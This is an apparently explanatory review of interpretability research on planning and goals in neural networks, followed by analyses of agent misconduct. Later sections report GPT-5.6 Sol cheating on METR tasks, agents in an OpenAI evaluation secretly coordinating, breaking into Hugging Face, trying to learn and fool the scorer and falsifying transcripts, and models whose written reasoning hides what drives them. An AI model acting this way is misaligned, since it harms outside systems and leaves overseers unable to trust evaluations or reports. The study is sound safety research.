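In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans. They looked for a separate value for each plan and found none. The extra thinking time that a level needed also had little relation to how much work a standard search program did on it. A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by four researchers from the earlier study, described the network as a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function.

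The new evidence supports part of that change. It shows competing partial routes, a quantity that separates them, and a mechanism that picks the stronger, but not a total score for each complete plan. The network counts as an optimiser if local competition between partial routes is enough, but someone who thinks an optimiser must compare whole plans by an explicit objective could reasonably disagree.

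### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a much larger network, with 109 million weights, from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with a hand-written search, but they studied the network without it. The network alone picks a move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It was trained on the results of searches by an earlier version, so training would have favoured developing some substitute for search.

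"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000 because the network Leela solved them and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, the team slightly altered each position in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect among squares with no special role in the puzzle would, on average, lower a 50% probability only to about 37%.

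They also found a component that passes information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this link, one of about 1.5 million like it, could lower the probability the network gave the correct move from 50% to below 18%. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights.

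This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines of play, and they did not test whether the network does this. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh near the limit, and some evidence that the network considers more than one branch.

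### Good play from habit

The chess puzzles were chosen because they are hard to solve without calculation. In an ordinary position, the same network may rely on learned heuristics, such as a preference for knight moves that attack two pieces at once. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) states in its subtitle that "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead" in a chess-playing network, where a prior is a tendency to favour some moves before any calculation. If so, a network could find a winning line and still play a move that merely resembles good moves from its training, so evidence of look-ahead would not be enough to predict its choice.

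The Sokoban network also has habits. It extends its plans more readily in straight lines than around turns, and a small change to an obstacle's shape can alter its plan for no good reason. In one simple level, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a network is playing by habit. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network that has no memory between moves and so cannot use extra thinking time. A probe could still read its future box pushes, with a score of 84.5, because the network worked out its plan afresh before each move. The simpler recurrent network that Guez and colleagues tested gained nothing from extra thinking time, but it may therefore still plan rather than rely on heuristics.

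### What access to the network adds

Unlike a table of memorised moves, the Sokoban network contains a plan that experimenters can read and alter, and the agent then carries out the altered plan. Understanding this mechanism also helped Taufeeque and colleagues fix a failure. The network, trained on 10-by-10 boards, solved winding levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones. They saw that activity faded as a route grew longer, so they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, and the network then solved such levels up to 25 by 25. Its earlier failures on the larger boards would have looked the same if it had lacked the goal or had never learned to plan.

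The most detailed account covers one small network design and one game, Sokoban. The team found the same main parts in four more networks of that design, but other designs may work differently. The account also does not explain how the agent decides to switch between boxes. The plan is unusually easy to find in Sokoban because the network's channels have the same layout as the board.

All these researchers knew the goal in advance, so they didn't have to discover it from the activations. Bush and colleagues, for example, changed a box's route to a target and found that the box still ended up on a target, but they already knew that the network's goal was to fill targets.

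## Evidence of goals and plans inside language models

Researchers have looked for optimisers and plans inside language models, with mixed results. The search is difficult because a language model has no game board that could be used to work out where a plan might be, and its goal usually comes from a sentence in its prompt.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt lists several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabelled one, a language model will often supply the right label. This is called *in-context learning*. The model's weights do not change, so any learning must happen in its activations. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues propose that the network learns by running gradient descent on a small internal model. If so, a network trained only to predict would contain an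 optimiser. They call such networks "mesa-optimizers".

The argument concerns *attention*, which transformers use to combine information from different places in a text. Transformers are the networks behind nearly all language models. At each place, the network computes a query, a key and a value. To update one place, it multiplies that place's query by the keys of the other places, then uses the results as weights in a sum of those places' values.

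This sum can equal a step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the inner model is a line, y = wx. One step of gradient descent on half the average squared error changes w by

Δw = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ) xᵢ,

where η sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x therefore changes by

Δw · x = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)(xᵢ x).

An attention layer computes the same sum if its values are the errors yᵢ − wxᵢ, its keys are the xᵢ and its query is x.

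Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, η is 0.2, and w starts at 0. The values are 2 and 4, and multiplying the query by the keys gives 3 and 6. The layer predicts 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. It also subtracts the line's new predictions from the example answers, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. Each layer halves the distance to the correct answer, 6.

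This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, the team trained a one-layer network on a constant supply of new regression problems, each with ten examples. After rescaling, the trained weights were so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. The network also got worse in the same way as gradient descent when inputs were larger than any in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. A 2023 sequel, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extends the account to networks that predict each next element of a sequence.

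Most of these networks omitted softmax, which ordinary transformers use to turn attention scores into proportions. The match was weaker when the team restored softmax.

Even the one-layer network has an accurate description other than gradient descent. When w starts at 0, the layer adds up the example answers, weighting each by how closely its input matches the new one. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, which involves no loss function. Von Oswald and colleagues accept the equivalence but argue that kernel smoothing does not describe deeper networks, which correct their predictions repeatedly.

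### From small networks to language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Results from networks trained solely on regression problems support only the first claim.

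Shen and colleagues' main argument against the second claim is that the order of examples affects a language model's output but not the result of gradient descent on the whole set, which adds up the examples' errors. When the team gave LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta, the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than when they trained it on those examples, even using versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. This counts against an exact equivalence, but a language model could still run gradient descent as one part of a process that is sensitive to order for other reasons.

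The team also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which uses gradient descent to change the model's own weights. They gave the model the same examples under each method and recorded the ten most likely tokens. The lists from prompting and fine-tuning agreed less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. This was also true when they fine-tuned only part of one layer, where the inner model might be. They could not try every possible part, and they call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

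Another of their arguments, based on how many of the weights are zero, is weaker. For a model of LLaMA's size, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so other sets of weights could perform the same computation.

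Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, compared activations in newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families. Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples produced different activations, especially in the middle layers. With four labelled film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning gave a Qwen3 model 65% accuracy on new reviews, but accuracy rose to 90% when the team first trained the model to reproduce the activations that prompting produced. These results are strong evidence that in-context learning does not work the same way as fine-tuning, but only indirect evidence against a small inner model that learns within the activations.

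*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers apparent but not conclusive support for the gradient descent account. It considers a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network, and proves that the prompt can be deleted without changing the block's output if the block's weights are changed in a particular way. As the prompt grows one token at a time, these weight changes form a sequence, which the paper shows can be written as gradient descent.

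But they also point out that someone could write any sequence of changes this way. Suppose a weight goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4. With a step size of 1, the first change is a step downhill on the loss −2w, and the second is a step downhill on the loss w. In general, a change of g is a step of size h down the slope of

L(w) = −gw/h.

Any series of weight changes can be described as gradient descent if a new loss can be invented for each step, just as any series of robot twitches fits a utility function that lists them. The theorem holds even for a network with random, untrained weights, and the network never computes the weight changes. Describing them as gradient descent is informative only if the loss has some independent connection to the task. Dherin and colleagues derive the usual squared error exactly for simplified attention with specially chosen weights. For ordinary attention, they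 rely on experiments with small transformers that learn linear functions.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem but leaves models trained on language to future work. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question. There is good evidence of internal gradient descent in small networks trained on regression, but not in language models. Even if a language model did run gradient descent internally, the inner loss would measure how well the model fitted the examples in its prompt, which is different from an agent's goal about the world.

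### Choosing a rhyme in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) gives more direct evidence that language models plan. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet, using features, which are patterns of activation that stand for recognisable concepts. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, although the model writes one token at a time and could have written most of the second line before looking for a rhyme.

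They then changed the activations at that point. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green", which did not rhyme. The word chosen in advance therefore affected the words before it, as a plan should. Arghal and colleagues list this work among several studies in which language models select later output before producing the tokens in between.

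The model considered both "rabbit" and "habit", which looks like the first stage of a search, but this does not show that it scored them against an objective. The plan also covers only one line of verse. A model could plan every line this way without pursuing a goal throughout a long task.

### Maps and plans in the grid agent

The grid agent, GPT-OSS-20B, needs many moves to reach its goal, so it could have a longer plan inside it. Its behaviour only partly supports the description "it is trying to reach the goal", because useless keys attracted it. When two routes were equally short, putting a useless key on one of them also reduced the agent's success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%.

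When Arghal and colleagues hid each cell until the agent came near it, the agent needlessly retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, did the same. Both models reasoned about their current position and largely ignored their earlier moves.

To look for an internal map, the team recorded activations just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. They then trained a probe to identify what was in a cell from these activations and the cell's coordinates. On grids 11 cells wide, a linear probe labelled only 39% of cells correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer labelled about 76% correctly. The model therefore seems to encode the map nonlinearly, although a more flexible probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

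The resulting map is imprecise. The probe identified 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. When limited to one cell, its prediction was on average less than two moves from the real goal, even on the largest grids. It was less reliable at identifying walls, which matter most in a maze.

To look for plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves from the activations. It predicted all ten at once, so it could not work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. A larger decoder did not consistently do better, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the maze itself. The model's written reasoning changed what they could recover:

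| Information decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% correct | Under 7.3% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Wrong by 3.2 moves on average | Wrong by 2.7 moves on average |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move. Another possible reason the next move becomes easier to predict is that the model has usually chosen it by the end of its reasoning, so the activations may partly record what the model has just written.

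The 7.3% accuracy for five moves is far better than random guessing, but random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often go straight. If the agent repeated its previous move 65% of the time, a decoder that could read only the next move, with 41.5% accuracy, could predict the same direction for all five moves. It would be right in about 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or 7.4%, of cases. Showing that the activations contain a route would require a comparison with this kind of guess.

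### Mistaken moves and mistaken maps

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map, but the share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate map could account for a substantial share of the failures.

They also report that 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right on the real grid when the grids were smallest, and 61.1% when they were largest. Combining these figures with the agent's overall accuracy gives about 13 moves in every 1,000 that fit only the map on the smallest grids, and 86 that fit only the real grid. On the largest grids, about 128 fit only the map and 131 fit only the real grid.

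The real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did on small grids, and about equally well on large ones. If the agent navigated by the decoded map, that map should have predicted its moves better than the real grid did. The network may have a more precise map than the probe can recover, or the agent may not use this map much, because a transformer can look back at the text of the grid whenever it chooses a move.

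The team also considered up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal, to allow for the blur. The agent's moves then fit the map better than they fit the real grid. This is weak evidence that the agent uses the map, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct.

Interventions would be better evidence, but so far they have not shown that the agent uses the map. In 456 trials, Arghal and colleagues patched activations from an altered grid into a single layer, and the model's move never changed. Patching all layers did change the move, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, and patching just before the answer is close to giving it a different answer, so neither result locates a map or a goal. They think the information may be spread across layers. In Sokoban, by contrast,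 changing the plan in just one layer sent the agent along a different route.

### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can identify goals by looking inside a network. One of their reasons is *multiple realisability*, which means that different mechanisms can produce pursuit of the same goal. A probe that works on some networks may therefore fail on others. This is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, but less serious for Arghal and colleagues, who trained and tested their probes on one network. But a single network may also contain several mechanisms for the same goal, so a probe for one mechanism may miss a goal that another produces.

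Their other objection is that part of a goal may lie in the environment. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Someone who knew everything about the mouse's brain, but nothing about its surroundings, could not tell that it was looking for cheese. Internal evidence is therefore incomplete, but it could still reveal that the mouse would also run to a yellow sponge, which nobody could learn from watching it find cheese. Similarly, the grid agent may represent only "the square marked G" and depend on the prompt for the rest of its goal.

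Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the mouse brain tracks progress through a task. An animal might not need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. The same could be true of the grid agent, whose activations contain a rough estimate of its distance from the goal.

### A test on small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks to test whether goals leave a recognisable trace. Each network learned one of two tasks, both of which involved separating two groups of points with a straight boundary. The researchers then trained linear and non-linear probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, both kinds of probe performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

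But the weights must contain the information that the probes failed to find. The weights determine a network's answers, so if the two tasks require different answers for some points, running the network on those points will show which task it was trained on. The information is hard to extract because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and one task requires the product ab to be positive while the other requires it to be negative. Weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) suit the first task, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) suit the second. No straight line separates these two pairs, so a linear probe must fail. A non-linear probe could learn the rule here, but larger networks have many more equivalent settings, and 1,000 examples may be too few.

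Probes of activations in a single network avoid much of this difficulty. A given activation comes from the same part of the network on every input, so a probe can learn what it represents from thousands of examples. In separately trained networks, different parts may do the same job. Rajcic and Søgaard's result is therefore a reason for caution about detecting goals from the weights of unfamiliar networks, but it has little bearing on the probes used on GPT-OSS-20B.

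Their networks also had no goals in the sense that matters for agents. A linear classifier does not choose actions or compare plans, so its "goal" was only the task it had learned. A fairer test would train many agents to pursue different goals and record their activations in the same situations. Researchers could then check whether a probe identified the goals of agents it had not seen, and whether changing the activations the probe read changed what those agents pursued.

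## Records of agents at work

Probes and interventions require access to a network's activations. When an agent misbehaves at work, investigators often have only a record of its commands, its messages and perhaps its written reasoning. These records cover long, difficult tasks that small experiments can't reproduce. But nobody has varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so several goals may fit the same record.

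### One agent, three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, measures an agent by its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task the agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

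The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. When Sol cheated on a task, the result does not show whether it could have solved it honestly. Discarding such tasks left no data for several of the long ones, which are the most informative about a long horizon.

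If "it does the task" describes Sol correctly, Sol will keep to the rules even when it sees a shortcut, and will fail openly if the task is too hard. If "it optimises the score" is correct, Sol will cheat wherever cheating looks more likely to earn credit than honest work. On any task without a shortcut, we would expect the same behaviour under either description. Sol's cheating therefore shows that the first description isn't true of its behaviour in general, but does not show that it was optimising the score when it worked honestly.

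Which score the agent is supposed to be maximising also matters. METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, so an agent that maximised METR's final score would avoid cheating that METR was likely to notice. Sol's behaviour fits better with maximising the result of the automatic tests, or with a habit of trying shortcuts that had worked in training. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. If a clearer rule stopped Sol from cheating, that could mean either that Sol had misunderstood what the task allowed or that it had concluded cheating would no longer earn credit.

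### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks agents to exploit known security flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and most of the others on Sol.

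Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". They considered this a more important motive than stealing answers.

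Part of their evidence is that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. A paper about ExploitGym had also led the agents to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Stolen answers would not have passed that check, but details of the scorer might have helped the agents get past it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had, so their behaviour makes sense only given what they believed about the scorer.

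The rest of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
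| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to establish which motive mattered more. When the labelling agent chose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Even this division is uncertain, because an agent might have wanted records of earlier attempts in order to learn how the scorer had treated them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Levine's description of agents that got their goal from another agent is also incomplete, since only a quarter of the agents in the table cited a direct assignment.

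Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully. They relied on Sol for their analysis, though it had taken part in the attack and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They also could not run the internal model to see what it would do under other conditions, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. The circumstances make the investigators' judgement plausible, but the percentages are not measurements of the agents' goals.

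### Pursuit of reward

In both cases, the agents may have been pursuing reward, or whatever they took to be the sign of it. The Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with the scorer supports this reading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on its current episode, which here means its own task. Some agents, however, deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others learn how the scoring worked.

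Many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it judged the risk to its own result too high. This pattern suggests that the agents cared mainly about their own scores and somewhat about the group's success. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking.

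This reading would be more likely if the agents behaved differently when only their beliefs about the scorer changed. If the investigators could rerun the evaluation and convince the agents that the scorer checked only the answer, reward-seekers should submit the answers they had and leave Hugging Face alone.

### Overextended pursuit of the task

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published before the investigators' report, interpreted the incident differently, as showing how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives they are given. On this interpretation, the agents were trying to complete the assigned task and went too far.

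OpenAI's figures give this some support. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the exchange if their tasks were harder or they reasoned for longer. The trouble therefore arose mainly where ordinary effort had failed. However, an agent that aimed only to maximise its score would also look for another way to score when its task was impossible.

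The agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts fit less well with the reading that they were trying to do the task. Their instructions required them to use one particular flaw, and they discussed this requirement at length. Falsifying a transcript would not meet the requirement, though it might earn them credit for meeting it.

An experimenter could separate the two readings by giving an agent a genuine solution that it knows the scorer will wrongly reject and a fake that it knows the scorer will accept. Submitting the genuine solution would be evidence that the agent was pursuing the task. The agents' interest in credentials doesn't help decide between the two readings, because access is useful for many goals, as the power-seeking theorems suggest.

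### Enactment of a character

The third reading starts from a language model's training on human writing. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, janus compares a base model to a simulator that can produce many characters. A character may have goals that the simulator does not. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), similarly describe a chat assistant as playing a part. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model may name different objects that all fit its earlier replies.

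Both accounts appeared before developers used reinforcement learning heavily on long tasks. In his essay, Amodei makes a related claim, that more recent models take on humanlike motivations from their training text.

The Hugging Face agents could have been acting out a story about hackers who discover one another. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the messages. They called themselves a collective, recruited volunteers and gave each other veto power. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. In the earlier experiments on goal drift, a record of another agent's actions could also draw a model away from its goal.

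The agents may have worked together simply out of learned habit, like the grid agent that collected useless keys. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool. It found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels during training, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

An experimenter could test the character reading by changing the role in the prompt, perhaps from a competitive hacker to a cautious auditor, while keeping the task, rules and scorer the same. A large change in behaviour would favour this reading, especially if unrelated traits such as tone also changed. The experimenter would have to check that the new role had not changed the agent's beliefs about the rules or the scorer.

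OpenAI has preliminary results from a less controlled change of this kind. When it used the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold. Those instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds, and may have changed the character, the agent's understanding of its task or its expectations about reward.

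Even if the character reading is correct, an agent playing a hacker can break into a real company if it has working tools.

### A controlled test for reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change a model's beliefs about its grader and define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends causally on those beliefs. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about this and answers 4.

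Models may distrust such claims in a prompt, so the team put the beliefs into the weights. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages. The first copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing certain steps in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy learned the opposite. The team then measured

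grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second).

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. If the training had only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

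The team applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little. In another test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. Late in the run, its honesty depended much more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty.

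The method was checked on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit faulty rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned the behaviour less strongly.

This comparison is far better evidence of reward-seeking than a transcript, because the two copies differ only in the beliefs the team gave them. But it concerns o3 before safety training, not the models that attacked Hugging Face. It also does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to protect another goal.

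### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

The case that the scorer motivated the agents depends heavily on what they wrote while reasoning. One reason to take that reasoning seriously is that they wrote openly in it about cheating and falsifying the record of their actions, yet seemed uninterested in disguising the reasoning itself. Another is that OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of their reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so overt, but warned that a sharp drop in visible misconduct in future models could mean they had learned to evade detection.

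Written reasoning can still misrepresent the computation behind an answer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and that its reasoning often does not match its final action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced a more direct mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, the model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it, but wrote as if it had calculated forwards.

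A stated motive is better evidence when it predicts a choice that requires the agent to give something up. One agent wrote that an experiment threatened its own result and then gave up the experiment, which supports its stated reason. The absence of a stated motive is weaker evidence. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from people, but they say their searches could have missed clearer cases.

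Reasoning that began as part of a role can still influence an agent's actions, because the model's earlier text is part of its input when it generates the next command. Researchers could measure this influence by editing a sentence about the scorer in that reasoning partway through a task, then comparing what the agent does next with and without the edit.

### The lesson of ape language research

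Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the earlier research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

In a famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have signed "water" for the water and "bird" for the bird, and a single observation could not settle which. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of Nim, another chimpanzee, whom he had raised and taught, and concluded that many of Nim's signs imitated or responded to his teachers' prompts.

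The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could compare hundreds of agents and trace messages to the agents that wrote them, which is much stronger evidence than an anecdote. The warning about human traits also has a practical answer. Describing the agents as trying to learn about the scorer helps predict what they would look for next, whatever their inner life, and the break-in was harmful however the agents are described.

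But having many transcripts does not remove the problem of interpretation. The labels in the table of reasons describe motives that the agents expressed, and none of them means "continued the pattern in the messages" or "repeated a habit from training". Another AI system assigned the labels and tended to accept the agents' own viewpoint, so counting its judgements makes them easier to compare but not independent of that viewpoint.

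In a June progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents partly by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to avoid detection. It draws these incidents from public reports, private reports by companies and cheating in its own tests. Such a collection can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often, because it includes few uneventful runs.

After the attack, METR called for investigations that go beyond reading transcripts. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the second question requires rerunning the models under changed conditions. Only OpenAI could allow that for the internal model behind most of the attack, and it has locked the model's weights away.
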